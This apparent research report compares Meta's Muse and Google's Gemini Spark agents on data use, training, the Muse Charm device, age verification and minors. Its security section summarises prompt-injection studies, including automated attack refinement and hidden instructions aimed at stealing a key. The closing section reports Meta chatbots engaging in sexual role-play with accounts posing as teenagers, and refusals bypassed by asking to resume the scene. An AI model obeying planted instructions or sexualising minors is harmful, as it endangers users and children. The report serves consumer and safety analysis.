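Muse users can opt out of AI training and keep using the agent, but Gemini Spark users apparently can't. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the accompanying questions and answers explain that Gemini Spark works only with a setting called Keep Activity turned on. This setting lets Google use saved activity to train its AI models, and human reviewers read some of it.

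Google is clearer than Meta about how long it keeps data. It deletes saved activity after 18 months unless the user chooses another period. But if a reviewer has read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes their copy. Google separates these chats from the user's account before passing them to outside reviewers.

Google's position on age resembles Meta's. A Google product page describes what appears to be Gemini Spark under the name Tasks in Gemini. Google offers it free to "18+ users" in six countries, including the US, Canada and Japan. Connections to other apps stay off until the user turns them on.

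Gemini Spark has also drawn criticism over privacy. Roth (2026) wrote in *Google’s AI future demands trust — and your personal data* that it gave Google a "whole new level of access" to people's information. The access is less new for Gmail users' emails, which Google already stores.

Tenable's *The Trifecta* described three security flaws in Gemini tools other than Spark, one of which could have exposed users' saved information and location. Google has fixed all three. Nobody appears to have published a collection of staff complaints about Spark like the one Reuters obtained about Muse. Spark may be more reliable, or fewer of its problems may have become public.

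### Muse and Gemini Spark compared

| | Muse | Gemini Spark |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | US on 8 September 2026, EU on 7 December | Announced on 19 May 2026, followed by a gradual release; Google's help page excludes the EU and UK |
| Age limit | 18 | 18, on the page for Tasks in Gemini |
| Data it can reach | Email, calendars, payments, health data, smart home devices and Meta's own apps | Gmail, Calendar, Drive, location, earlier chats, connected apps and signed-in websites |
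| When it asks first | Before sensitive actions, such as sending email or buying something | Before sending messages, changing data, buying something or submitting a web form |
| What it can do without asking | Lower-risk tasks that the user has authorized | Some changes, such as bulk edits to private to-do lists |
| Storage | A Secure VM for each user, with no announced deletion period | Saved activity, deleted after 18 months by default, plus data on a remote browser and computer |
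| Training | On by default, but users can opt out | Apparently unavoidable while using the agent |
| Advertising | Meta says it doesn't share conversations or VM data with its ad systems | Google says it doesn't use chats to show ads |
| Reported problems | Private pages open to strangers, and messages read through broad permissions | Criticism of its access to data, and fixed flaws in other Gemini tools |

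Neither promise about advertising covers all purchase records. If a user buys something through Gemini with Google Pay, Google may use the transaction history for advertising, depending on their settings.

Google runs each task in the business version of Gemini Spark on a separate, temporary virtual machine, according to Duke University, so Meta isn't alone in isolating its agent. At Muse's launch, Meta said the Secure VM offered protections that "no other agent provides". Its Confidential VM is a stronger claim to be different, but Meta has yet to deliver it.

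### How often do attacks succeed?

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, published one of the more detailed studies, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, in May 2025. The researchers ran automated attacks against successive versions of Gemini. In one method, a program with no access to Gemini's inner workings wrote possible attacks, tried them, dropped the failures and improved the promising ones until one worked.

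In a test involving email, this method succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, SecurityWeek reported. Google had trained the newer model to ignore planted instructions, which clearly helped but did not reliably stop a persistent attacker. Google therefore also uses other defenses, including filters and requests for confirmation, according to its *Mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

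Newer models resist such attacks much better. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) includes tests of five models by the security company Gray Swan. The testers chose a set of harmful goals and tried to achieve them with attacks hidden in material that an agent would read. The table shows the share of goals for which at least one attack worked.

| Model | 1 attack | 10 attacks | 100 attacks |
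|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.0 | 6.1% | 31.8% | 66.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 0.3% | 3.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 6.5% | 30.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.0% | 9.4% | 45.5% |

Meta's model improved a lot between April and July and did better than Google's. The right-hand column matters most for a personal agent, because an attacker can send a hundred emails at almost no cost. Attackers still achieved nearly one in ten of their goals against Claude Opus 4.8, the most resistant model.

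These figures don't measure how often Muse or Gemini Spark fails. The testers examined models without the protections companies add, such as Sentinel. Meta has since released Muse Spark 1.3, and Google launched Gemini Spark on a different model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Android Authority. Gray Swan also ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at settings that may have made them look weaker than they were.

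Results also depend heavily on the task. In another of Meta's tests, a model worked on 50 real programming problems while an attacker hid instructions in the project's documentation, aiming to steal a secret key that the testers had planted. Against Muse Spark 1.1, a single attempt succeeded in 24.2% of cases, and at least one of five attempts succeeded in 68.2%. The attacks may have worked so often because an agent has good reason to follow a project's documentation. A family's agent might have similar trouble with a forged letter from a school, though this test didn't cover that.

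An Anthropic study suggests that approval requests are a weak safeguard. The company paid 1,053 developers to work with its programming agent, Claude Code, and partway through each session it replaced an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it, Willison reported in August 2026. An automated check called auto mode would have blocked 89% of those actions.

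Muse users might do better because a request to email a named person is easier to understand than a line of code, and because Meta tries to keep requests rare. But users may be distracted, and most aren't developers. The study gives some support to Meta's decision to have Sentinel check actions instead of asking the user about each one, if Sentinel works about as well as Anthropic's system.

Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to attack Claude Code. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. Willison said he would love to believe that Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation. Zero successes in 720 attempts is an excellent result, but it is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, which could mean thousands of thefts if attackers targeted millions of users.

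Christodorescu and colleagues, who include researchers from Google and Meta, described 11 attacks on agents and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek and Claude Code. They concluded that attackers could carry them out without sophisticated technical tools. These cases show that the danger exists outside the laboratory, but not how common it is.

### When an agent does damage without an attacker

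An agent can also cause harm when nobody has planted instructions for it. In one of the recent cases Axios cited, an OpenClaw agent accidentally deleted files belonging to its user, Summer Yue of Meta. Yue worked at an AI company, so she presumably understood the technology better than most people who will install Muse.

Narrow permissions help more with a mistake like this than blocking strangers' emails, which does nothing to prevent it. Meta acknowledged that its Rule of Two doesn't protect people against an agent's errors, invented information or excessive permissions.

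Google advertises Gemini Spark for a similar job, clearing out an inbox. A parent who asks it to archive old school newsletters could lose track of the one with the form for next week's trip. Gemini Spark should ask before changing data, and Google provides a link for reversing some of its actions in Gmail and other Google services. Muse's audit trail at least lets users find out what happened.

People can usually undo a bad purchase more easily than a leak. Meta noted at the launch that Link's purchase protections cover Muse and include free returns on some items. These protections don't help a parent whose agent has sent a child's medical history to the wrong family.

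### Which risks depend on Meta?

If Dana, the hypothetical mother from an earlier example, replaced Muse with Gemini Spark, the new agent could still read the email in her inbox about the epilepsy of her son's friend Ravi. Ravi's parents still wouldn't have agreed to this. Google acknowledges in its privacy notice that it processes "personal data about others" when, for example, someone asks Gemini to summarize a message from a named contact.

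If Dana uses Gmail, switching would at least leave her email with one large company instead of two, though she might have to accept training on her conversations. She would still have to worry about hidden instructions, mistakes and approving something without reading it, as she would with any agent that can read her email and act for her.

Some of Muse's risks would go away. Dana's son wouldn't see Jolly on her phone or want a Muse Charm for his school bag. Dana would also no longer have an assistant that Meta instructs to keep a page on everyone she knows and to contact her when it has nothing to report. Google uses chats to generate "personalized insights", but its documents don't mention pages about individual people. Gemini Spark might still keep such pages, since Meta's launch announcement didn't mention Muse's either.

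Meta could change much of this without making Muse less useful. Muse could still book flights and answer emails with a plain icon and no keychain device. Meta can't remove the basic security risk as easily, because Muse needs private data, text from other people and a connection to the outside world to do most of what Meta sells it for.

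## Would a toy-like assistant attract children, and is it always listening?

Muse Charm probably isn't always listening. Meta says the device doesn't record unprompted, and accounts of the finished version describe a button or fingerprint press that starts each conversation. This addresses much of the concern about constant recording, although a single press could start the device taking notes on an entire meeting. It is less certain whether the design attracts children. Studies have found that many children trust and confide in lifelike machines once they meet them, but they haven't shown that children want this device.

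### What Muse Charm is

Meta began taking orders for the device on 1 December 2026, less than three weeks after TechRadar published the experts' warning, and set the launch for 3 December, according to MacRumors' *Meta Launches $299 Muse Charm* (2026). Gizchina's *Meta Muse Charm Is Here* (2026) reports that Meta sells it only to people aged 18 or over in the United States and has announced no European release.

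Jacob Krol, covering the September announcement in TechRadar's *Meta just announced an AI Tamagotchi*, described the Charm as a tiny silver square with rounded corners and what looked like a wrist strap. The front is mostly a 2-inch touchscreen that shows the owner's Muse character. The device also has a speaker, microphones, a fingerprint sensor, a 5-megapixel front camera and a 9-megapixel rear camera. Meta promises up to 24 hours on one charge.

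The Charm also has its own 5G connection, and the price includes the first 12 months of service. Owners need a phone with the Muse app to set it up, but can then leave the phone at home. TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget with its own* (2026) notes that Meta hasn't published what a data plan costs after the first year.

For families, the mobile connection may matter more than the cameras. Many parents limit what a child can do on a phone or filter the home Wi-Fi, but neither measure would affect a separate device that connects through Verizon. A teacher who collects phones at the classroom door might not think to collect a key ring. But someone has to link a Charm to a Muse account before a child can talk to it, so the child would need a cooperative adult or their own account.

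### Does the Charm record all the time?

The experts raised this concern before the device went on sale. *Meta launches $299 Muse Charm AI pendant as Zuckerberg expands wearables push* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Meta has since said the microphone and camera will not be always on and the Charm will not proactively record. The cameras take pictures only when the owner asks or taps the screen.

Descriptions of the controls fit this. Meta advertises the device with the words "One press. Then ask for anything." Cool Hunting's *Slow Is Smooth* (2026), an article about the Meta studio that designed the Charm, says a single touch on the fingerprint sensor wakes the agent. Gizchina describes pressing a side button and then unlocking the device with a fingerprint. Both may be describing the same control, since many phones combine the button and the sensor.

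A fingerprint is a good way to start a recording because it is hard to give by accident. Smart speakers listen for a spoken "wake word", and they sometimes mishear ordinary conversation and start recording. Keys in a bag may press a button, but they can't supply a fingerprint. If the Charm requires a fingerprint every time, a young child who finds it can't start a conversation either, unless a parent has registered the child's finger.

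Sunil reports that owners can activate the cameras by voice, which requires the microphone to be on already. Presumably voice activation works only during a conversation that the owner has started with a press. Meta's statement would be misleading if the Charm listened for camera commands all day, but nothing in these accounts suggests that it does.

So far the evidence on whether the Charm is always listening comes mostly from Meta's statements and the way the controls work. Outside researchers could check this fairly easily. They could connect a Charm to Wi-Fi, leave it untouched for an hour beside people who are talking, and compare the amount of data it sends with the amount it sends during an hour in a silent room. Encryption would hide the content but not the amount. Compressed speech takes up roughly 7 megabytes an hour, so a continuous stream should stand out. The test could miss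 recordings that the Charm stored and sent later over 5G, so the researchers would need to run it for several days and monitor that connection as well.

Even a clean result would apply only to the software tested. The Charm has the microphones, battery and connection it would need to record for much of the day, and Meta could presumably use an update to change when the device listens. Buyers therefore depend on Meta keeping its promise, much as Muse users depend on the company's policy of not looking inside the Secure VM.

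### A whole meeting from one press

The Charm can take notes in meetings, and Meta's product page shows it doing so live. The owner has to ask for this, so it isn't ambient recording. But it can capture a long conversation among people who didn't ask for it, and after half an hour they may forget that the small silver square is on the table.

A mother might use the Charm at a conference with her son's teacher. It would be useful there, because worried people forget much of what they hear. If the teacher mentions that another boy has been hitting her son, the notes may include that boy too. TechSpot reports that Meta hasn't said how long it keeps recorded meeting audio. If Meta deleted the audio once Muse had written the notes, the mother would have little more than she could have written by hand, but if Meta kept it for years, the company would hold the teacher's voice and everything she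 said about both boys.

The cameras raise a similar problem on a smaller scale. At the September announcement, Zuckerberg called the Charm the fastest way to talk to Muse and "to show them what's going on around you" (Fried, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg predicts Muse will become a "personal superintelligence" for billions*). For a father at home, that often includes his children. If he shows Muse the contents of the fridge, he may also send it a picture of his daughter standing in front of it.

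The Muse app can also take in sound and video. Meta added real-time voice conversations and live video chat in September, according to Fried. A video chat sends images continuously, so it could reveal more of a family's living room than a single photograph from the Charm. But the user has to start the chat, and most people recognize the gesture of holding up a phone.

### What people nearby can notice

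Even if the owner has given a device permission to record, people nearby may not know it is recording. Meta's smart glasses address this problem with a small light that comes on during recording. Meta said in July that it would disable the camera if somebody tampered with the light (Moon, 2026, *Meta says it will disable the camera on its glasses*). Neither Gizchina's list of the Charm's features nor TechSpot's mentions a recording light. The Charm could still have one, though a light that warns bystanders would be worth advertising.

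| Device | When it records | What people nearby might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Charm microphones | After a press, and possibly for a whole meeting | The owner speaking to it, or the screen if it faces them |
| Charm cameras | When the owner asks or taps the screen | Somebody pointing the device |
| Muse app | During a voice conversation or video chat | Somebody talking to a phone or holding it up |
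| Meta's camera glasses | When the wearer takes a photo or video | A light on the frame |

Young children may miss all of these signs. A spoken announcement at the start of each recording would help a six-year-old more than a light would, but it would also annoy the owner.

If the Charm records only after a press, though, a parent's connected email probably reveals more about a child than the microphones do.

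### Meta's separate pendant

Some news reports, including Sunil's, call the Charm a pendant, but Meta has been working on a separate AI pendant. According to The Decoder, The Information saw an internal memo by Alex Himel, Meta's vice president of wearables, that listed the pendant among Meta's plans, with internal testing due to start in spring 2027. The memo gave no specifications, but the pendant could have a camera.

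The Charm's controls are a poor guide to how the pendant will work, and vice versa. People wear a pendant on the outside of their clothes for hours, so it would be well placed to record everything around them. Krol pointed out that people don't wear the Charm, and a microphone in a pocket or at the bottom of a bag mostly picks up rustling. The worry about ambient recording may fit the later pendant better, but only if Meta builds it to record its surroundings.

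### Do children trust lifelike machines?

The objection to Jolly depends partly on children trusting a friendly machine more readily than adults do. *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), by Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues, describes an experiment that tested almost exactly this. Participants were given the easy task of saying which of several lines matched another in length. Three small humanoid robots sat with them and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. The 60 adults resisted the robots, but the 43 children, aged seven to nine, often went along with them. The children got 87% of the answers right when they were alone but 75% with the robots, and 74% of their wrong answers matched what the robots had said.

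That result is worrying for an agent that sometimes invents things. If Muse tells a father that his son's soccer practice is canceled, he may remember that it has been wrong before, but his eight-year-old may simply believe it. However, three robots put more pressure on a child than one voice from a key ring, and the experiment measured agreement about lines, not trust in general.

Children may also treat a machine as someone they can confide in. In a 2012 study by Peter Kahn and colleagues, 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. The session ended when a researcher put the robot in a closet while it objected. In interviews afterward, most children said Robovie had feelings, could be a friend and could be trusted with secrets. The 15-year-olds held such views less strongly than the younger children, though more than half still saw the robot as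 a social being.

People in another room controlled much of what Robovie did, so the children met a machine that could converse far better than autonomous robots could in 2012. This makes the study more relevant to Muse, which can hold a conversation by itself. The age pattern suggests that misplaced trust is a greater concern for primary school children than for older teenagers, though older teenagers are probably more able to get a Charm.

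In 2022, a Cambridge University team led by Nida Itrat Abbasi had 28 children, aged 8 to 13, answer questions about their wellbeing from Nao, a humanoid robot about 60 centimeters tall. Some told the robot things they hadn't shared in questionnaires. The researchers saw this as a possible benefit because it might help adults notice a child who is struggling. The same openness is a risk if the machine belongs to a company that keeps what children say, or to a parent who can read it later.

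All three studies used robots with bodies, and the children met them in sessions arranged by researchers. Jolly is an animation on a screen about the size of a large postage stamp. It might affect children less for that reason, or more because it is there every day and remembers what its owner said last week. The studies support the claim that children can trust a lifelike machine too much. They provide no evidence about whether a child would pick the Charm in a shop, since none of the children had to choose.

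### What tests of AI toys found

Toys with a chatbot inside are a closer comparison in that people can buy them and children use them at home. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, tested several for its *Trouble in Toyland 2025* report. Some discussed sexually explicit topics in depth or offered advice on where to find matches and knives. Some acted dismayed when the tester said it was time to leave. Kumma, a talking teddy bear that ran on an OpenAI model, had the worst results. Its maker, FoloToy, stopped selling it, then resumed sales after a safety review.

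Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, published its own assessment of AI toys in January 2026. It judged 27% of the toys' responses unsuitable for children, including some about self-harm and drugs. It advised parents not to give AI toys to children aged 5 or under, and to be extremely cautious with children aged 6 to 12.

These tests show that a soft body and a friendly voice don't make an AI model suitable for children, even when the product is made for them. Meta designed Muse for adults, so the company has less reason to keep adult subjects out of the conversation. If a nine-year-old asked a Charm about something frightening in the news, Muse might reasonably answer as it would for an adult.

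The comparison is imperfect. Muse Spark is a newer model than the one in Kumma and may handle the same questions better. But most AI toys can only talk, whereas Charm users can also have Muse send messages and buy things. Owners can review and approve these actions on the device, Gizchina reports. A child might approve one instead, as on an unlocked phone, and the 2-inch screen has little room to show what the action is. Testers could check how Muse responds to a child by asking it PIRG's questions in a seven-year-old's words, including in a long conversation, where the toys' safeguards tended to weaken.

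An older toy shows why the signal to bystanders matters. In 2017, Germany's telecommunications regulator banned My Friend Cayla, an internet-connected doll, as a hidden surveillance device. The regulator objected that the doll could transmit a child's conversations without the parents' knowledge, and the ban didn't require proof that it recorded all day.

### Adults like cute things too

The early enthusiasm came from adults, which gives Meta's defenders a good reply to the charge that Jolly must be for children. Among those adults were the technology writers Krol, who called the Charm "just as cute" as a Tamagotchi, and Diaz, who wrote in a headline that everyone seemed to be in love with it.

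Meta's advertising for the device also seems aimed at adults. The examples on its product page include taking live meeting notes, finding a cheaper flight to Rome and reminding the user to bring the cake to Maya's 30th birthday. The studio that designed the Charm works under Alan Dye and Billy Sorrentino, whom Meta hired from Apple, and Cool Hunting covered the device as a piece of design. The Charm costs $299 plus a monthly data bill, which Meta would probably not have chosen if it wanted to sell mainly to ten-year-olds.

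The Tamagotchi comparison is also weaker than it looks. A Tamagotchi needed care and died if a child ignored it for too long. That was a large part of its hold on children, and it led some schools to ban the toy. Meta hasn't described anything similar for the Charm. Owners dress and name the character but don't have to feed it. The Charm does offer what Meta calls "timely suggestions", such as something fun to do indoors on a rainy weekend, so it can still draw attention when nobody has pressed anything.

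The Charm could still appeal to children. Many products attract both adults and children, and parents who bought their teenager a more expensive phone could afford a $299 device. The Charm also went on sale three weeks before Christmas, and a parent might give it to a twelve-year-old as a safer alternative to a phone because it has no social media apps.

### What would decide the matter

The best evidence would be the ages of the people who use the Charm. Sales records alone can't show this, because buyers must be adults and may be buying a gift. An independent survey could ask parents whether a child in the household uses a Charm, how often, and whether the child's fingerprint is registered on it. The toy-like look would be a minor concern if children regularly used one Charm in fifty, but if they used one in five, Meta would have trouble calling the device an adult product.

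Such a survey wouldn't show that the design was responsible, since children also borrow plain black phones. To test the design's effect, researchers could show children and adults two versions of the same device, one with Jolly and one with an ordinary icon, and ask which they would rather have. If children preferred the Jolly version by a much larger margin than adults did, that would count against Meta. If Jolly raised the device's appeal about equally in both groups, Meta could fairly say that people of all ages like cute things.

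Meta could supply some of this evidence. It knows how many Charms it has sold, how people use them, and what its market research found about the character before the launch, and it could publish this information without identifying customers. The first useful figures will probably come after the holidays, once people have received Charms as gifts.

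## Does the 18-and-over rule keep minors out?

The rule probably stops some minors, but a determined sixteen-year-old may well get past it, and it does little about a child who picks up a parent's phone. Meta's launch announcement for Muse doesn't describe an age check. On its other services, Meta asks users for their birth date and then looks for signs that they lied. Nobody appears to have published a count of minors using Muse.

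### What Muse might ask at sign-up

Age assurance means checking or estimating a user's age. A company can ask for a birth date, rely on the age in an existing account, estimate age from the user's face or behavior, or require a document.

Meta and ABC News explained in September how to get Muse through the app, the website or WhatsApp, but neither mentioned how Meta would confirm that a user was at least 18. Meta may still check users' ages, since launch announcements rarely describe sign-up screens.

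Meta likely checks a user's age through their existing Meta account, among other possible methods. Social Media Today reported that Muse connects to users' Facebook and Instagram profiles, so Meta could look up their birth dates there. Meta asks for a birthday when someone opens a new account by email to use its AI glasses, and the minimum age is 13 in most regions.

This would stop teenagers who gave their real birthday, but it could miss those who lied about their age when they signed up. A ten-year-old who claimed to be 13 to join Instagram will be 18 in Meta's records when she is really 15, so she wouldn't have to lie again to get Muse.

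In *How Do We Know Someone Is Old Enough to Use Our Apps?* (2021), Pavni Diwanji, then Meta's vice president of youth products, called the request for a birthday an "age screen" and wrote that the company restricted people who made repeated attempts. That stops a child from trying one year after another, but most twelve-year-olds can work out a suitable year the first time.

Meta has stronger methods and uses some of them elsewhere.

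| Meta product | Who may use it | Evidence of age |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram and Facebook | 13 and over | A typed birthday and an estimate from activity, with ID or a face scan in some cases |
| Quest headsets | 10 and over, with a parent's help for the youngest | A birthday, and sometimes ID or a refundable $1 card charge |
| AI characters | Adults only, during a pause for teenagers | A birthday and an age estimate |
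| Muse | 18 and over | Not described in the launch announcement |

Meta's AI characters are the closest precedent. When Meta paused teenagers' access to them, it also blocked people "who claim to be adults but who we suspect are teens", according to its *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025). Meta could block suspected teenagers from Muse in the same way.

Age checks may also differ across the three ways of reaching Muse. Hussain (2026) reports in *Meta Expands Instagram Teen Accounts, Uses Apple's Age Range Signal* that Meta has begun using an age signal from Apple in Australia. A parent sets up the teenager's device, the app store assigns an age range, and Apple passes it to the developer each time the teenager downloads an app. But someone who opens muse.ai in a browser or messages Muse in WhatsApp doesn't download the Muse app, so this kind of check would give Meta no new signal.

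### How Meta looks for false birthdays

Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026) explains the method for Instagram and Facebook. Software searches a profile's posts, comments, captions and biography for clues such as a birthday party or a school grade. In some countries it also scans photos and videos for general visual signs that someone is underage. Meta corrected the post in July to clarify that the software doesn't use biometric data or identify the people in the pictures.

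Behavior can also suggest a user's age. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta's $18 billion settlement bets on AI*, listed the posts people linger on, who their friends are and when they log in. For example, someone who is always offline during school hours is probably at school.

If Meta estimates that an account holder is under 13, it deactivates the account until they prove their age. If the user seems to be 13 to 17, Meta moves them to a Teen Account, which limits who can contact them and what they see. Meta does this even if they signed up as an adult, according to MobileSyrup's *Meta AI age detection feature is going global* (2026).

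Teenagers who try to change their birthday from under 18 to over 18 have to show ID or let Yoti, an age-checking company, estimate their age from their face. That rule doesn't apply to a teenager who opens a new account with a false birthday. Meta has to work out that she is a minor from her activity, and a new account has very little. If she opened it only to use Muse, it might have no school photos or links to classmates that indicate her age.

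### How accurate are the estimates?

Meta's May post gives no error rate. It says the technology has placed "millions of accounts" in teen protections in the US, Australia, Canada and the UK. The figure is good evidence that false birthdays are common on Instagram, though some of those users may have been adults Meta mistook for teenagers. It doesn't show how many teenagers the software missed. Hussain reported that Meta called the results encouraging in November, again without giving a percentage. Better figures may come from the August settlement, which sets targets for how many minors Meta may mistake for adults and requires outside audits.

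The gaming site Roblox has been more specific about face scans. Its chief safety officer, Matt Kaufman, said its system could estimate the age of people between about 5 and 25 to within one or two years, according to Ortutay. Some Roblox users have reported mistakes, and some experts question how reliable such tools are, especially for women and certain racial or ethnic groups.

Even if Kaufman is right, a two-year error matters most for people close to 18. A scan that puts a 13-year-old's age at 15 would still keep him out of Muse, but one that puts a 17-year-old's age at 19 would let her in. The same error in the other direction would turn away a 19-year-old.

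### A worked example

Suppose 500,000 minors try to join Muse in a year and Meta checks all of them. Every figure in this table is assumed, including the error rates.

| Age | Minors who try | Share wrongly accepted | Minors let in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 100,000 | 0.5% | 500 |
| 14 | 100,000 | 0.5% | 500 |
| 15 | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 16 | 100,000 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 17 | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 |
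| All | 500,000 | 3% | 15,000 |

Meta could truthfully say that this check stopped 97% of minors, but 15,000 would still get in. Two-thirds of them would be 17, and getting access to an AI agent a few months early is not really the danger the child safety groups have in mind. The 2,000 who would be 15 or younger are more worrying.

Meta could catch most of the older minors by requiring ID from anyone who looked younger than 21. But if Muse had a million users aged 18 to 20 (another assumed figure), most of them would also have to show ID, so Meta would collect hundreds of thousands of adults' IDs to keep out at most 15,000 minors.

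### How often do minors get past other limits?

Australia has provided the biggest recent test of an age limit. Since 10 December 2025, it has barred certain social media platforms from letting children under 16 create or keep an account, according to eSafety, its online safety regulator. Eight months later, teenagers' use had returned almost to its previous level, the news agency AFP reported in Gulf News' *Meta’s teen crackdown hinges on a system nobody trusts*.

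AFP gave no figures, but attributed the recovery to virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide where a user is. With a VPN, a fourteen-year-old in Sydney can appear to be in a country without the ban. A VPN would help her much less with Muse, because the 18-and-over limit is Meta's own rule rather than one country's law. Teenagers may also try harder to get back to Instagram, where their friends are, than to get an assistant that books flights. The Australian result suggests how determined teenagers can be, but for these reasons it is a poor basis for estimating how many use Muse.

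The evidence from France may apply more directly. Many children there get around age rules with their parents' help, according to the communications regulator Arcom, cited by Gulf News. A father who thinks Muse would help his daughter organize her homework could open an account for her in his own name, without a VPN.

Some parents may also overlook the limit. Apple's *Meta AI* listing rates Meta's earlier chatbot as suitable from age 13. A parent who has already approved that app for a child could easily assume that Muse has the same rating.

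### Routes an age check misses

Suppose a mother proves her age to Meta with a passport. Her nine-year-old son borrows her phone to watch videos, opens WhatsApp and finds Muse in the list of chats. The age check doesn't stop him from using it, because Meta checked his mother's age, not his. He can also ask about anything Muse has learned from her email, which he couldn't do from a new account of his own.

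A shared computer creates the same problem if somebody stays signed in to muse.ai. When Google objected to Meta's proposal that app stores should check ages, it said the plan left out "desktop computers or other devices that are commonly shared within families", Ortutay reported. Google runs an app store and doesn't want to check ages, but its objection is reasonable.

Meta could look for signs of a child in the conversations, but this would be difficult with Muse because adults raise many of the same topics. A mother helping her eighth-grader with algebra homework can ask the same question he would, and many adults will mention permission slips and school lunches when they use the agent for family errands.

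Mistaking an adult for a minor would also be more disruptive on Muse than on Instagram, where Meta can move the person to a Teen Account until they prove their age. OpenAI similarly gives suspected minors a restricted version of ChatGPT. Meta hasn't announced a teenage version of Muse, so it might have to lock the adult out of an agent that was managing their calendar. That gives Meta a reason to be lenient when it isn't sure of someone's age.

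Even if the fingerprint sensor stops a child from secretly borrowing a Muse Charm, a parent can unlock it and hand it over. Meta's *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (2026) says people can buy one through Muse or at Meta Lab stores. A shop assistant can ask a customer's age, but can't know whether the customer will give the Charm to a child.

Simple precautions would make it harder for children to use Muse on borrowed devices. Parents can lock their phones and set up separate profiles on the family computer, and Meta could let users put a passcode on Muse itself. None of these steps requires Meta to learn more about the family.

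### The privacy cost of stricter checks

A company can't identify minors without checking adults' ages too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argues that "every system demands users hand over sensitive and immutable personal information". People can't change their face or date of birth after a leak, as they can a password.

A breach at an outside age-verification company may have exposed the government IDs of 70,000 people who used Discord, a chat service, according to Gulf News. Meta promises to delete IDs within 30 days. That limits what a thief could take at any one time, but a busy service would always hold a month's worth.

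Estimating age from activity avoids asking for a passport photo, but it requires analyzing what people do. The EFF fears that the settlement's age checks will entrench surveillance by Meta. For Muse, how much more privacy a person loses to an age check would depend largely on how they use it. Showing a driver's license gives up relatively little more for someone who has already connected an inbox and a bank account, but a lot for someone who only wants a dinner recipe through WhatsApp.

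Meta could also ask for a card payment, which it already accepts as evidence of age for its Quest headsets. A payment reveals less about the user than a passport, but it's weak evidence that someone is 18 or over, since many teenagers have debit cards and others could use a parent's.

France has a more promising method, called "double-blind", for checking ages on pornography sites. An independent company confirms that a visitor is old enough without learning which site they want to enter, and the site receives the confirmation but not the visitor's identity. Meta could use a similar system to confirm that a Muse user is an adult without seeing an ID. The user would still have to trust the independent company, and the check wouldn't detect a nine-year-old using a verified adult's phone.

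Whether stricter age checks are worth it depends partly on which children are at risk. The checks would help most with teenagers who sign up alone, but they wouldn't protect children who appear only in a parent's files.

### Is there a count of minors using Muse?

The published usage figures don't separate adults from minors. In *Muse Just Beat ChatGPT's Launch 3-to-1*, Dominguez (2026) reported estimates from Apptopia, an app analytics company, that Muse had 642,000 daily mobile users in the US twelve days after its launch. If 1% of them were minors, that would be about 6,400 children and teenagers a day, or about 64,000 if 10% were. Both percentages are guesses, and nothing published so far favors either.

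Meta may be able to do better. Montana's attorney general has demanded its documents on minors' use of Muse and on how well its age verification works, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026). Meta could start by counting the Muse users whose linked Instagram accounts it has already moved to Teen Accounts. The count would miss children using a parent's phone and minors who had also fooled Instagram about their age, and it would include a few adults mistaken for teenagers. But Meta should be able to produce it from existing records, without asking users for identification.

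## What happened when minors used Meta's earlier AI chatbots?

Meta's earlier chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with test accounts registered as 13-year-olds, and in later tests they missed clear signs of self-harm. Until August 2025, an internal Meta document allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The company has since retrained the chatbots, given parents some oversight and stopped teenagers from using its AI characters. Most of the public evidence comes from adults posing as teenagers, so it shows what the chatbots could do but not how many children had such conversations.

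The tests covered both Meta AI, the assistant open to people aged 13 and over, and AI characters, which are chatbots with names, personalities and, often, invented life stories. Meta made some of the characters, and its users made many more.

### The Wall Street Journal's tests

The first major investigation was The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users*, published on 26 April 2025. After learning that Meta staff were worried, the newspaper held hundreds of test conversations over several months, posing as users of different ages.

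Some of the testers used Instagram accounts registered to 13-year-olds and began by giving their age and school grade. Meta AI still took part in sexual scenarios and often worked the user's age into them. In one conversation, it took part in a sexual scenario in the voice of the wrestler John Cena with a user who said she was 14. Meta had paid Cena and other celebrities for their voices and had assured them that it would not use those voices in sexually explicit conversations.

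Meta AI often refused, or suggested something innocent instead, such as building a snowman. But testers could regularly get past a refusal by asking the chatbot to return to the previous scene, which takes no technical skill.

Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative. A spokesman said the use it described was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". Meta also said sexual content made up 0.02% of its AI's responses to users under 18 over 30 days, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*.

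That is one response in 5,000, which supports Meta's claim that most teenagers used the chatbots for other things. But the number of teenagers affected depends on how many responses there were and how the sexual ones were distributed. If under-18s received 50 million responses in a month (an assumed figure), 10,000 would have been sexual. Those could have gone to 10,000 teenagers who each received one, or to 200 who each received 50 in a long conversation. The second case would involve fewer teenagers but probably harm each of them more.

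Meta's staff had found the same problem, which makes the word "hypothetical" harder to defend. One employee wrote in an internal note that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts", even if the user said they were 13.

### Why Meta loosened the limits

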